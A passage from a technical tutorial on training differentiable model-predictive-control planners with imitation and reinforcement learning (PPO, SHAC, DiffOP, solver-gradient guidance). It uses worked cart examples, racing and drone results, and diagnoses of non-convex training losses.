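That limitation can lead Q-learning to a suboptimal policy. Suppose b = 0.5 and r = 1 are fixed, the cost is the original one, and only q is learned. The controller can represent the best policy, since q = 1.789 gives the optimal push. But if Q-learning uses only data from the cart's own pushes, it settles at a q of about 1.01. The cart then pushes 0.40 of the gap each time, and its total cost is 30% higher than the optimum. The forecasts for those pushes are exactly right, so Q-learning has no error to correct. Random pushes would reveal errors in the forecasts for other pushes, but no single value of q could remove them all.

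The theorem also requires V* to be finite at the states the model predicts. If crossing a limit has infinite cost and the wrong model predicts a crossing, the cancellation fails. The theorem proves that a suitable cost exists, but not that training will find it, because the construction uses V* and Q*, which are already the solution to the whole problem. The corrected planner also still predicts the wrong states. From a gap of 1.5, it makes the optimal push of 0.927 but predicts a remaining gap of 1.04, when the real one is 0.57. A state constraint would therefore still act on the wrong gap.

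### The planner as the actor in PPO

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used, tries random variations of the policy's actions and makes the variations that worked well more likely. It limits how far each update can change the policy.

Romero and colleagues used PPO to train the racing-drone policy described earlier, which they call actor-critic MPC. The cost map and the planner together are the actor. During training, the drone receives a random action drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on the planned one. The critic network estimates the value V of each state, and the advantage measures whether the action did better than the critic expected:

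A = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, s the old state, s′ the new one, and γ a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

For the cart, suppose the planned push is 0.75, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.2 and the random draw gives 0.85. The log-probability of that draw changes with the planned push at a rate of (0.85 − 0.75)/0.2² = 2.5. The planned push changes with q at a rate of 0.375, so the log-probability changes with q at a rate of 2.5 × 0.375 ≈ 0.94. The policy gradient is this rate times the advantage, so q goes up if the push did better than expected. The calculation uses the derivative of the planner but not of the reward, so the reward can jump when the drone hits a gate.

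If the planned push is at the motor limit, its derivative with respect to q is zero, so that step contributes nothing to the gradient for q, however good or bad the random push was. The noise is added after the planner and can turn a planned push of 1 into 1.2, so the simulator has to enforce the action bound during training. Romero and colleagues remove the noise when they deploy the policy, so the drone receives the planned action itself.

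#### Training the critic on predicted states

Romero and colleagues also use the predicted states in each plan as extra training data for the critic, in an extension they call model-predictive value expansion. They compute the rewards the drone would earn along the plan and add the critic's value at its end:

target = r̂₀ + γ·r̂₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r̂_(H−1) + γ^H·V(ŝ_H)

The hats mark predictions, and H is the number of predicted steps. Each state along the plan gets such a target, so the critic trains on the kind of states the planner predicts. This requires a model that is accurate over H steps and a reward computable from predicted states.

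They tested value expansion on hovering, where the drone starts at a random position and orientation within a one-metre cube and has to come to rest at its centre. Each run used about 2 million samples. They varied λ, which sets how much the critic's targets rely on long stretches of recorded rewards. The planner with value expansion learned faster than the network policy, especially at low λ, where the targets depend less on recorded rewards and more on predictions. But the baseline had neither the planner nor value expansion, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Training the planner without value expansion would make that possible.

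#### Learning curves by track

Romero and colleagues compared the planner with a generic network policy on three tracks. They tuned the initial exploration noise for each policy separately and kept the best result.

On the vertical track, the planner learned from fewer samples than the network and reached a higher reward. The drone's rotors push only towards its own top, so the fastest way down is to flip over and thrust towards the ground. Training can get stuck on the easier solution of cutting the thrust and falling. The planner also had an advantage on SplitS, a track designed by a professional pilot, where the drone has to fly through two gates, one directly above the other. On the fairly simple horizontal track, the network learned just as well. Romero and colleagues suggest that the manoeuvres there take little exploration to discover, so prior knowledge of the physics helps less.

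Their exploration test supports this explanation. They trained both policies on the vertical track with four initial noise levels, from 0.22 to 0.6. At the low levels, the planner did well but the network failed to reach high rewards.

On SplitS, the planner earned a higher reward but its laps were slightly slower, averaging 5.13 seconds against the network's 5.09 in the simulator with nominal dynamics. Training the two-step planner also took about 33 times as long, so only a very large saving in samples could have reduced the training time.

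### Learning cost and dynamics without a critic

Bian, Feng and Shi (2024), in *DiffOP*, train the cost and the dynamics together and don't use a value function. Their method, also called DiffOP, runs the policy with random noise around the planned actions and records the total cost L of each run. It estimates the gradient of the expected cost by averaging the following expression over several runs:

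L · Σ (∂u*/∂θ)ᵀ·(u − u*)/σ²

Here u* is the planned action, u the action taken, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. This is the cart calculation above, with the cost of the whole run in place of the advantage. The estimate is noisy because a good action in a bad run counts as bad. Bian and colleagues average ten runs per update and cut off large random deviations, which also helps them prove convergence under certain conditions.

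Bian and colleagues tested DiffOP on a cart-pole, a two-link robot arm and a quadrotor, with five runs each. The baselines were Gros and Zanon's Q-learning and a variant that adds deterministic policy gradients, which shift the planned action to lower the estimated cost. DiffOP learned faster and reached a lower cost on all three systems, while the baselines often settled on worse solutions. This fits the cart example, where Q-learning stopped at a poor value of q because its forecasts were already correct. But Bian and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, and a method's results can depend heavily on tuning.

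They also trained policies to restore the voltage in a simulated power network with 13 connection points. The table gives the average over 500 test scenarios, with lower numbers better:

| Policy | Cost while restoring the voltage | Cost after settling |
|---|---|---|
| DiffOP, replanning at every step | −6.81 | −0.11 |
| Planner, Q-learning with policy gradients | −6.11 | −0.10 |
| Planner, Q-learning | −4.62 | −0.07 |
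| TASRL, a specialised neural policy | −6.76 | −0.11 |
| Stable-DDPG, a specialised neural policy | −5.61 | −0.09 |

DiffOP clearly beat the other planners but was only slightly ahead of TASRL, whose figures come from an earlier paper. The training method therefore mattered more here than the choice between a planner and the best neural policy. Both neural policies have control theory built in, so the comparison doesn't show how a generic network would perform.

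DiffOP learned part of the dynamics, but this learning could not weaken the constraint in this experiment. The constraint limits the reactive power that the equipment injects, which the planner calculates exactly by summing its own adjustments. Training changed only the matrix that predicts voltage from injected power, so a constraint on voltage would have depended on what was learned. It is worth separating known equations from learned ones in this way.

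### Gradients through the simulator and the planner

PPO and DiffOP infer from random variations how an action affects the reward. If the simulator is differentiable, one can compute this effect instead. Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC) runs the policy for a limited number of steps, T, and maximises

r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_(T−1) + γ^T·V(s_T)

averaged over many parallel simulations. The gradient passes from the rewards back through the simulator to each action, and from there through the planner to the cost map. The critic accounts for everything after the last step.

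Consider a rollout of one step for the cart, with a gap of 1.5 and q = 1. The planned push is 0.75 and a gap of 0.75 remains. A good critic adds a future cost of 0.618 times half the squared remaining gap. Pushing slightly harder changes the total at a rate of

0.75 − 0.75 − 0.618·0.75 = −0.46

The first term is the extra effort, the second is the saving on the gap at this step, and the third is the saving at later steps. Multiplying their sum by the planner's derivative of 0.375 gives a gradient of −0.17 for q, so training raises q. A single rollout without noise is enough to find this direction. Without the critic, the first two terms would cancel and q would stay at 1, however often the cart repeated the rollout.

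The short rollout also makes training more stable. Zhang and colleagues found that training on their racing task was unstable when they backpropagated through long rollouts, but stable when they used SHAC with rollouts of 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds of driving. However, SHAC needs a simulator that supplies derivatives and a reward that is mostly smooth. A fixed penalty for ending an episode early has zero gradient, so it can affect the policy only through the critic.

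### The racing comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared planners and direct neural policies under both PPO and SHAC. The task was to follow a fast reference trajectory around an oval track in simulation. They tuned the learning rate of each method separately and averaged over five runs:

| Policy and training method | Normalised return | Transitions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, SHAC | 0.98 | 3.3 million | 7 min |
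| Planner, PPO | 0.79 | 13 million | 5.35 h |
| Direct policy, SHAC | 0.72 | 13 million | 5.7 min |
| Direct policy, PPO | 0.72 | 13 million | 2.7 min |

A return of 1 means no tracking error, and 0 is the worst return they observed. A transition is one simulated control step.

The planner's advantage over the direct policy was 0.07 with PPO and 0.26 with SHAC. Switching from PPO to SHAC improved the planner by 0.19 but did not improve the direct policy. A comparison using only PPO would have missed most of the planner's benefit.

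The test favoured the planner. The simulator used the same vehicle parameters as the planner's model and left out load transfer between the wheels, so the two differed mainly in their numerical integration method. Zhang and colleagues did this to keep model mismatch from affecting the comparison of training methods. The reward, mainly a weighted sum of squared tracking errors, was also close in form to the planner's cost function.

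The direct policies added limited corrections to the steering and torque commands of a conventional tracking controller, so they were not fully generic networks either. The controller gave them a reasonable starting point, but the limits may also have capped their performance. Both stopped at 0.72, and a version with wider limits would show whether the limits or the training was responsible. Zhang and colleagues later trained a planner for a full-scale car with varied friction, which tests its behaviour under less favourable conditions.

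### Counting solver calls

Training the planner with PPO took 46 times as long as training it with SHAC, although PPO used only four times as many transitions. The rest of the difference comes from how often each method solves the inner problem.

PPO collects a batch of transitions and passes over it several times, ten in this experiment. On every pass, it computes the probability of each recorded action under the current policy. The cost map has changed since the action was taken, which changes the planned action, so the planner has to solve the problem again. A neural policy only has to evaluate its network again, which takes little compute.

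SHAC uses each batch for a single policy update. It keeps the solutions from the rollout and differentiates them, so it needs one forward solve and one backward pass per transition. At the other extreme, TD3, a method that stores old transitions and draws on them repeatedly, needs new solves both for its critic and for its policy. Zhang and colleagues timed one update with 8,192 new transitions:

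| Method | Forward solves per transition | Backward passes per transition | Total solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 1 | 1 | 0.72 s |
| PPO, ten passes | 11 | 10 | 8.35 s |
| TD3 | 31.7 | 10.2 | 23.11 s |

Over the full training runs, SHAC made 3.3 million forward solves and PPO made about 144 million. PPO made 44 times as many because it used four times as many transitions and needed 11 times as many solves for each one. This almost fully explains the 46-fold difference in training time.

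By contrast, PPO trained the direct policies in less than half the time SHAC took, because evaluating a network again takes little compute and PPO doesn't have to differentiate the simulator. The habit of reusing data as much as possible comes from policies that are quick to evaluate, and it can be a bad choice for a planner.

### Exploring the weights instead of the actions

PPO can avoid the repeated solves by treating the planner as part of the environment. The network then outputs cost weights, and PPO adds random noise to them. Later passes over the data need only the probability of the recorded weights, which PPO can compute from the network without running the planner. Engineers call this weights-varying MPC because the cost weights change during operation while the model and constraints stay fixed.

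Adding noise to q before the planner applies the limit also keeps the actions within their bounds during training. If the cart samples a q of 1.2 instead of 1, it pushes 0.82 from a gap of 1.5. From a gap of 3, it still pushes 1, which is the limit.

PPO used in this way ignores the derivatives that a differentiable planner can provide. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues, 2026) uses them to guide training. At each step, the method computes how the seven cost weights should change to improve the predicted plan. This solver gradient has little noise, but it is based on the planner's model rather than the real outcome. PPO therefore still optimises the measured return, and the method reduces the solver gradient's influence as training progresses.

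They tried four ways of adding the gradient to PPO, on two simulated race cars with ten runs each. The simulators modelled tyres, load transfer and aerodynamics in more detail than the planner did, so the model was deliberately imperfect. The table shows how many fewer samples each version needed to beat the best average return of plain PPO:

| Use of the solver gradient | Monza | Yas Marina |
|---|---|---|
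| Enlarge or shrink each policy update | 60.0% | 70.6% |
| Pull poorly performing weights towards a suggested target | 53.3% | 70.6% |
| Adjust the estimated advantage | 53.3% | 47.1% |
| Give the gradient to the critic as an extra input | 46.7% | 35.3% |

Using the solver gradient alone needed far fewer samples but gave a worse policy. In a separate comparison at Monza, with one run per method, this approach reached a return of −81.87 after 6,000 samples. Plain PPO reached −38.31 after 1.94 million samples, and the version that scales the updates reached −33.17 after 810,000. The model was good enough to find a decent policy quickly, but the best policy required feedback from the simulator.

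The physical improvement over PPO at the end of training was small. The average distance from the racing line was 3.4 centimetres, compared with 3.5 for PPO, but the average speed error was higher (0.15 m/s versus 0.14), as was the peak jerk, the rate of change of acceleration (42.6 m/s³ versus 26.6). The main benefit is therefore faster learning. All the learned policies in this study contained a planner, so it does not show whether planners perform better than generic networks.

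It is also unclear why scaling the updates helps so much. In the training phases that Zarrouki and colleagues analysed, the average alignment between the solver gradient and PPO's gradient was close to zero. The average scaling factor was close to 1, although in the early phase the factor reached one of its limits in about half of the updates. The solver gradient may correctly indicate which updates to enlarge or shrink, or the variation in step size may help by itself. Repeating the experiment with a random direction in place of the solver gradient would distinguish between these explanations.

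### When fewer samples mean less training time

Training time is roughly the number of transitions multiplied by the time per transition, which includes the simulator step and every forward and backward solve the method performs for it. A planner can reduce the number of transitions needed while making each one much slower.

In the racing comparison, training took about 0.012 milliseconds per transition for the direct policy with PPO, 0.13 for the planner with SHAC and 1.5 for the planner with PPO. The planner with SHAC used a quarter as many transitions as the direct policy, but each took more than ten times as long, so training took 7 minutes instead of 2.7. The planner with SHAC also reached a much higher return, which the direct policy might never have matched. A fair comparison of training times would measure how long each policy takes to reach the same return.

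The planner with SHAC would have finished first if each transition had taken a few hundredths of a millisecond longer to simulate. Simulating contact, airflow or camera images can easily add that much time.

Using fewer samples shortens training most directly when both methods do the same work per sample. In experiments by Zarrouki and colleagues, plain PPO took 45 minutes for 2 million samples on a laptop, and the guided versions took 20 minutes for 1 million. Both solve the inner problem once per control step, so halving the samples roughly halved the time.

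On a real machine, collecting data takes far longer than solving the inner problem. At 50 control steps per second, each transition takes 20 milliseconds to collect, and a million take 5.6 hours. Even with PPO, the planner would add only 1.5 milliseconds per transition, so it would save time overall if it needed about 7% fewer transitions than a network. But SHAC needs derivatives that a real machine can't provide, so it would have to take them from a learned or simplified model. Exploration on real hardware can also be dangerous. Zarrouki and colleagues trained in simulation because exploring near the limits of a full-scale race car is unsafe and expensive.

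## Why learning the parameters is non-convex, and what to do about it

Imitation and reinforcement learning both improve a planner by changing its parameters in small steps that should lower a loss. If the loss is convex, meaning its graph is shaped like a bowl, small enough steps reach the best parameters from any starting point. The cart's inner problem is convex because its cost is a parabola in the push. The outer problem of learning the parameters usually isn't convex, even if the solver finds every plan exactly. Training can therefore stop at poor parameters, or at parameters that produce the right actions from a wrong model.

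### A convex plan can give a non-convex loss

Suppose that q = r = 1 and the true b is 0.5. A one-step expert with the correct model pushes

u = e·b/(b² + 1)

which is 0.4 of the gap. The learner knows q and r and has to find b from the expert's pushes. From a gap of 1.5 the expert pushes 0.6, and the loss is half the squared difference between the two pushes.

A learner with b = 2 also pushes 0.4 of the gap, so it imitates the expert perfectly. The push is small when the motor is weak, because pushing achieves little, and also when the motor is strong, because little is needed. In between, at b = 1, the learner pushes 0.75 of the gap and the loss is 0.011. The loss is therefore not convex in b, since a convex loss that is zero at two values of b would also be zero everywhere between them.

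Where gradient descent ends depends on where it starts:

| Starting b | Final b | Final loss | Predicted next gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Below −1 | Drifts to minus infinity | 0.18 | Approaches 0 |

The real next gap is 1.2, so the model with b = 2 predicts the cart's motion badly. Comparing the predicted next gap with the measured one reveals this error immediately. More demonstrations of the same kind would not, because the two models give the same push at every gap.

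When b is negative, the learner's model predicts that a forward push moves the cart backwards, so the learner pushes the wrong way. To get from b = −3 to the right answer, b must increase past −1, where the wrong push is largest. Decreasing b shrinks the wrong push immediately, so gradient descent keeps decreasing it. The loss falls from 0.55 at b = −3 to 0.28 at b = −10 and levels off at 0.18, the loss of a cart that doesn't move. The slope drops from 0.13 at b = −3 to about 0.0001 at b = −100, so the training log looks like that of a converged run.

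A positive lower bound on b prevents the drift, but removing the false solution at b = 2 takes more information. One way to provide it is to have the expert and the learner both plan two steps ahead and to include both pushes in the loss. The expert then plans pushes of 0.93 and 0.41, while a learner with b = 2 plans 0.62 and 0.10, so b = 2 no longer matches the expert. Training now reaches b = 0.5 from every positive starting value, but b still drifts away if it starts at −1.

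System identification avoids both problems in this example. The predicted next gap is e − b·u, which is linear in b, so the squared prediction error is a parabola in b with a single minimum. One observed step from 1.5 to 1.2 under a push of 0.6 gives b = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A rough estimate is still a useful starting point, since imitation training corrects any estimate between −1 and 1. Fitting the dynamics is this easy only when the unknown constants enter the equations linearly, but a fit to observed transitions is usually a better starting point than a random guess.

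### Eight random starts

*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* contains a small experiment that shows the same difficulty with more parameters. The expert and the learner were both planners with linear dynamics, three state variables, three controls and a horizon of five steps. They shared a quadratic cost and action bounds of −1 and 1. The learner had to find the 18 entries of the two 3×3 dynamics matrices by imitating the expert.

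Amos and co-authors ran the training from eight random initial models. Half the runs recovered the true dynamics and imitated the expert perfectly. The other half got stuck in local minima of the imitation loss, with models far from the true one. The paper describes the method as learning from controls only, but its printed loss compares states as well as controls. If the code used that loss, those runs got stuck even though they were also trained on the expert's states.

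Unlike the cart with b = 2, the stuck runs had an imitation loss that stayed above zero, so comparing the final losses of several runs would identify them. Restarting is therefore a sensible remedy. If each start has a 50% chance of success, five starts give a 97% chance of at least one success. But four successes in eight starts are weak evidence about that probability. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 84%, and at 16% a designer would need about 20 starts for the same 97% chance.

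Restarts are practical when training is quick. Ten training runs of Zhang and colleagues' racing planner would take 70 minutes with SHAC and more than two days with PPO. But restarts don't help choose between solutions with equal losses. With starting values of b spread evenly from −3 to 3, a third of the cart's runs would drift away, a third would end at 0.5 and a third at 2, and comparing their losses would rule out only the runs that drifted away.

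### Parameters that the data cannot separate

The cart's push depends only on the ratio of q to r, so multiplying both by 10 doesn't change how well the policy matches the expert's data. The loss therefore has a flat valley instead of a single lowest point. Because the loss is constant along the line from the origin through the current weights, each step of plain gradient descent moves at a right angle to that line, which always makes the weights slightly larger overall.

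Larger weights then slow training. At q = r = 1 and a gap of 1.5, du/dq is 0.375. At q = r = 10 the push is the same, but du/dq is 0.0375. The gradient step is a tenth as long and the weight is ten times as large, so the relative change is a hundredth as large. The symptom is weights that keep growing while the actions hardly change. Fixing either r at 1 or the sum of the weights removes the problem. A fixed penalty on slack also makes the scale of the weights matter, but then growing weights weaken the constraint, which is worse.

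Weights and goals can interfere with each other too, which is why Amos and co-authors alternated between them. They did not explain the instability, but the cart suggests one possible reason. Give it a target gap g, so that with b = r = 1 it pushes

u = q·(e − g)/(1 + q)

and let the expert have q = 1 and g = 0. From a gap of 1.5 the expert pushes 0.75. A learner with q = 1 and g = −0.3 pushes 0.9, which is too much. Lowering q to 0.714 would correct this, and so would raising g to 0. If training makes both changes at once, the push drops to 0.625, and the error has nearly the same size as before but the opposite sign. The next update can overshoot in the other direction.

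Alternating prevents the two corrections from adding up but doesn't determine which one was right. With q = 0.714 and g = −0.3, the learner matches the expert at a gap of 1.5 but not at 0.5, where it pushes 0.33 instead of 0.25. Demonstrations therefore need to cover a range of gaps. A smaller learning rate would also reduce the overshoot, but it would slow training. The bounded target offsets that Zhang and colleagues used for their full-scale car address a related problem by making the sensitivities of the quadratic and linear cost terms less unequal.

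### Gradients that point the wrong way

A local minimum and a faulty gradient can look alike in a training log, since the loss stops falling in both cases. Trying smaller and smaller gradient steps on the same data can tell them apart. If the gradient is correct and nonzero, a small enough step must lower the loss. If the loss rises however small the step, the gradient is wrong or the loss has a kink at the current parameters.

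The first check is whether the solver has converged. If solving the same batch again with a tolerance ten times tighter changes the gradient, the solver needs more iterations. If the solver never converges, the fallback is to compute the gradient by unrolling its iterations.

#### Several plans of equal cost

A converged solver can still give a misleading gradient if two very different plans have nearly the same objective value. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle in the middle of the road by moving 1 m to the left or right. The expert goes left and the learner goes right. The gradient describes how the plan on the right would shift, but gives no information about the plan on the left. Reducing the clearance to 0.9 m brings the car slightly closer to the expert's path, so the imitation loss falls as the car drives nearer to the obstacle.

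The symptom is a plan that switches to the other side of the obstacle after a tiny change in the parameters or in the solver's initial guess. Solving the same problem from several initial guesses exposes it. A designer can then choose the side before the planner runs, for instance with a separate decision rule, so that the planner has only one good route. Restarting the training doesn't remove the ambiguity, which is in the inner problem and returns whenever the car meets such an obstacle.

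#### Long gradient chains

When training differentiates through a simulation, the effect of an early action passes through every later step. Suppose a car near the limit of its grip amplifies a small disturbance by 20% per step. The effect grows about 340-fold after 32 steps and about 14-billion-fold after 128. The gradient then depends almost entirely on tiny details of the first few steps. In a strongly stable system, the effect shrinks instead. If a cart halves its gap at each step, only a thousandth of the effect remains after ten steps.

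In the racing comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept rollouts to 32 steps for this reason, but for the policy they deployed on a real car, they used 128 steps and capped the gradient's size. There is therefore no universal limit on rollout length. Plotting the gradient's size on a logarithmic scale against the number of steps is a better guide, because exponential growth appears as a straight line.

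Short rollouts depend on the critic, and an inaccurate critic biases the gradient. Capping the gradient's norm limits the step length, which prevents a single bad batch from ruining the parameters, but it leaves the direction unchanged even when that direction is meaningless.

### Saturated actions and kinks

Action bounds cause the opposite problem, where the gradient vanishes although the policy is still wrong. Let b = r = 1 and the gap be 1.5. The expert has q = 1 and pushes 0.75. The learner starts with q = 4, which would give a push of 1.2, but the motor limit holds the push at 1, so the gradient is zero. A learner that starts at q = 1.9 finds the expert's weight, while one that starts at 2.1 never moves.

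The loss has a kink at q = 2, where the motor limit becomes active and its slope jumps. Longer plans have one such kink for every action and state constraint that can switch on or off, and the loss is smooth between kinks. In a batch of simulated cars, different cars have different constraints active at any moment, and their gradients can conflict.

#### Smoothing with a barrier

Keeping some of an interior-point solver's barrier term in the planning cost removes the kink. With a logarithmic barrier, the term for the cart is

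−κ·log(1 − u) − κ·log(1 + u)

where κ sets the strength of the barrier. With the barrier, the distance to a limit times its multiplier equals κ instead of zero, so neither can be zero and the solution changes smoothly with the parameters.

With κ = 0.1 and q = 4, the cart's action u is about 0.929 instead of 1, and du/dq is about 0.023 instead of zero. The gradient of the loss is 0.179 × 0.023 ≈ 0.004, which is small but positive, so gradient descent lowers q. With κ = 0.01, du/dq falls to 0.004. A weak barrier smooths the kink but leaves the loss almost flat where the limit strongly constrains the action.

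Zhang and colleagues tested smoothing on a double integrator, a system whose action sets the acceleration of a mass. The planner used a six-step horizon, limited the acceleration to between −1 and 1, and tracked a reference it could not reach within that limit. Training adjusted a single tracking weight. The best weight was not obvious in advance because the outer loss balanced tracking and effort differently from the planner's own cost.

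Gradient descent from starting weights of 0.1 and 10 stalled with hard limits or with only weak smoothing. With enough smoothing, both runs crossed the kinks and reached the best weight of 1.1. This clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but a problem with one parameter doesn't need gradients, since trying a few dozen values would find the answer. On the racing task, Zhang and colleagues used κ = 10⁻⁴ and did not train a version without smoothing, so it is unknown how much the smoothing contributed to the racing returns.

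#### The price of smoothing

The barrier changes the plan even where the limits alone would not. With κ = 0.1 and the correct weight q = 1, the cart pushes 0.64 instead of 0.75. Training compensates by raising q to about 1.46, which makes the smoothed planner match the expert. If the designer then removes the barrier, the cart pushes 0.89, because the weight was learned for the planner with the barrier.

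The bias shrinks with κ. At κ = 0.01, training settles at q = 1.05, and the cart without the barrier pushes 0.77. Under the standard conditions for differentiable solutions, the error in the plan is roughly proportional to κ once κ is small. A good compromise is to start with strong smoothing and reduce it during training. In the cart example, the first stage lowers q from 4 to 1.46. That is below 2, so the ordinary gradient works again and can bring q to 1.

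Softening the constraints with slack doesn't replace the barrier. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with a quadratic slack penalty and no barrier. A high penalty of 1,000 left the kinks in place, and training stalled as before. With a low penalty of 1, both runs converged, but to a weight that performed suboptimally once the hard limits were restored.

#### Data away from the limits

Adding some easy starting states to the training set can restore the gradient without bias. From a gap of 1, the cart with q = 4 pushes 0.8 and the expert pushes 0.5. Neither is at the limit, and the gradient of the loss is 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012, about three times the gradient the barrier gave at a gap of 1.5. Starting with a low q also helps, because few actions then reach their limits early in training.

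Training on easy situations works if the same parameters also apply in hard ones. A cost map may output one set of weights for gentle driving and another for driving at the limit, so it learns little about the second set from gentle examples. Racing therefore needs data from near the limits, and smoothing is more useful when training on that data.

### When the planner's model gives the wrong gradient

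Differentiating a simulated or real run requires knowing how each action changes the next state. If the true dynamics are unknown, training can use the planner's own model to estimate this effect. The resulting gradient can have the wrong sign even when the solver, the plan and the differentiation are correct.

Suppose that one unit of push really closes one unit of gap, but the cart's model has b = 0.5. The weights are r = 1 for effort and q = 1 as a starting value for the gap, and the aim is to lower the true one-step cost with both weights at 1. From a gap of 1.5 the planner pushes 0.6, leaving a real gap of 0.9. Pushing harder changes the true cost at a rate of

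0.6 − 1·0.9 = −0.3

so q should go up. The model underestimates the effect of the push and gives

0.6 − 0.5·0.9 = 0.15

so training lowers q instead. It stops at q = 0.8 with a push of 0.5 and a cost of 0.625. The best value is q = 1.333, with a push of 0.75 and a cost of 0.5625.

Zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient from measured costs, without using the model or computing derivatives. For example, raising q from 1 to 1.1 lowers the measured cost from 0.585 to 0.573, so the next step should increase q. With many parameters, the method changes all of them slightly in a random direction, measures the change in cost and uses it to scale a step along that direction. On average, this gives the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the cost. A single estimate is noisy, and the noise generally grows with the number of parameters.

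Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Unknown Systems using Differentiable Model Predictive Control*, combine the two:

step direction = η·(model-based gradient) + (1 − η)·(zeroth-order gradient)

The weight η starts at 1 and shrinks during training, so the model speeds up early progress and the measurements later correct its errors.

One experiment compared the model-based gradient, the zeroth-order gradient and a mixture of the two on a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables. The planner used a linear model fitted to 100 recorded flights, while the simulated quadcopter was nonlinear. Training adjusted the cost weights for 300 iterations. With the model-based gradient alone, the cost fell quickly, but training then became unstable and failed to converge. The zeroth-order gradient alone made steady but slower progress. The mixture did best, although giving the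 model-based gradient more weight made early progress faster and the instability worse.

The final cost was 1,084.9, which is 0.3% above the 1,081.3 achieved by a controller tuned with the exact model. In a separate test with ten random seeds, the best costs ranged from 1,090.7 to 1,104.9, or 0.9% to 2.2% above the same benchmark. The method is still close to the best known result, but the 0.3% figure somewhat overstates how close.

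Two features of the test made the measurements easier than on a real machine. The planner had only 94 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a cost map has. The main run also changed the parameters by just 10⁻⁵ to measure the effect on the cost. This works well in a simulation without noise, but on a real quadcopter a gust of wind would change the cost far more than such a small adjustment. Larger perturbations would help with the noise but blur the cost more.

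### Matching the remedy to the symptom

Most of these problems have a quick test, which is worth running before changing the training method, because smoothing won't help a model with the wrong dynamics and restarts won't fix a solver that stops too early.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss levels off at different values from different starts | Local minima or drifting parameters | Train from several starts | Start from system identification, bound the parameters, restart |
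| Actions match but predictions are wrong | Several models give the same actions | Compare predicted and measured next states | Fit the dynamics to transitions; use a loss on the whole plan |
| Weights grow while actions stay the same | The data don't determine the cost scale | Multiply all cost weights by 10 and solve again | Fix one weight or the sum |
| Loss oscillates when weights and goals train together | Both correct the same error | Freeze one of them | Alternate the updates; vary the data |
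| Gradient changes with the solver's tolerance | Unconverged solves | Tighten the tolerance tenfold | More iterations, or unrolling |
| Plan jumps after a tiny change | Several plans have nearly equal cost | Solve from several initial guesses | Choose between the routes before planning |
| Gradient grows with the length of the rollout | Long gradient chains | Plot its size against the number of steps | Short rollouts with a critic; cap the gradient |
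| Gradient is near zero but errors remain | Saturated actions | Count the actions at their limits | Add unsaturated data; smooth, then reduce the smoothing |
| Cost falls quickly, then training becomes unstable | Wrong model in the gradient | Change a parameter and measure the real cost | Mix in zeroth-order gradients; improve the model |

Several causes can occur together. For example, a poor initial model may lead to saturated actions, which block the gradient that would have corrected the model. When causes overlap, it is best to address the solver, the dynamics and the cost in that order. The solver comes first because every other test relies on accurate plans.

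### What the convergence theorems prove

Several groups have proved that training a planner converges to a stationary point, where the gradient of the cost is zero. The best parameters are a stationary point if they lie strictly inside the permitted range and the cost is smooth there, but so are poor local minima under the same conditions.

#### DiffOP

The theorem of Bian and colleagues for DiffOP makes two main assumptions. The first is that the planned actions respond smoothly to the parameters, with bounds on both the first and second derivatives. The second is that the total cost of a run is bounded and that runs start within a limited region. With a suitable step size and enough runs per update, the following then holds with high probability:

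smallest ‖∇C‖² over K updates ≤ 16·L·(C₀ − C*)/K + 3ε

Here ∇C is the gradient of the expected cost, C₀ is the cost at the start, and C* is the lowest possible cost. L measures how sharply the gradient can change, and ε is the accuracy the designer asks for. The first term shrinks as training goes on, so at least one of the parameter settings visited, though not necessarily the last, has a small gradient.

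According to the abstract, the number of updates is proportional to 1/ε. Each update needs a number of runs that grows with 1/ε², so the total grows roughly with 1/ε³. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many runs.

The assumption about second derivatives fails at the cart's kink, where du/dq jumps and the second derivative therefore has no finite bound. Bian and colleagues show that their assumption holds for a class of planners with strongly convex costs and no inequality constraints. The theorem may not cover a planner whose limits switch on and off during training. A barrier would restore the smoothness, but a weaker barrier makes the second derivative larger and the theorem's step size smaller.

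#### Mixed gradients

The theorem for the mixed-gradient method allows kinks, but Zuliani and colleagues assume that the dynamics, the costs and the planner's output change at a limited rate with their inputs, and that the parameters stay in a bounded convex set. They also require the step sizes and the model's weight η to shrink at suitable rates. Because the model's total influence on training is finite, the guarantee depends in the long run only on the zeroth-order measurements, and the model need not be accurate.

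Zuliani and colleagues prove convergence to a "Goldstein Fritz-John δ-critical point", which is a weaker result than convergence to an ordinary stationary point in two ways. First, the gradients only need to cancel when combined across points within a small distance δ. This helps at kinks like the one in |x| at zero, where the slopes of −1 on one side and 1 on the other cancel. Second, the condition combines the gradient of the cost with the gradient of a penalty for violating state constraints, and the cost's weight may be zero. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a point where training can't reduce the violations any further and the cost is still poor. They leave the extra conditions that would exclude this to future work.

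#### Learning the model at the same time

Another approach is to improve the model during training until its gradients become accurate. *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros, 2026) alternates gradient steps on the planner with system identification from each run's data. The method requires that the unknown constants enter the dynamics linearly, that the noise is independent and bounded, and that every run excites the system enough to identify those constants. A cart that sits at the mark and never pushes would violate the last condition, because its data contain no information about b.

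Under these and some milder conditions, the method converges to a critical point of the expected cost with arbitrarily high confidence. The theorem doesn't establish that the result is "an optimal controller", the phrase used in the abstract. In a simulated quadcopter test, the method started with model constants that were off by 50% and brought the error below 1% in about 40 iterations. The cost then approached that of a controller with full knowledge of the system, so the critical point was a good one in this case.

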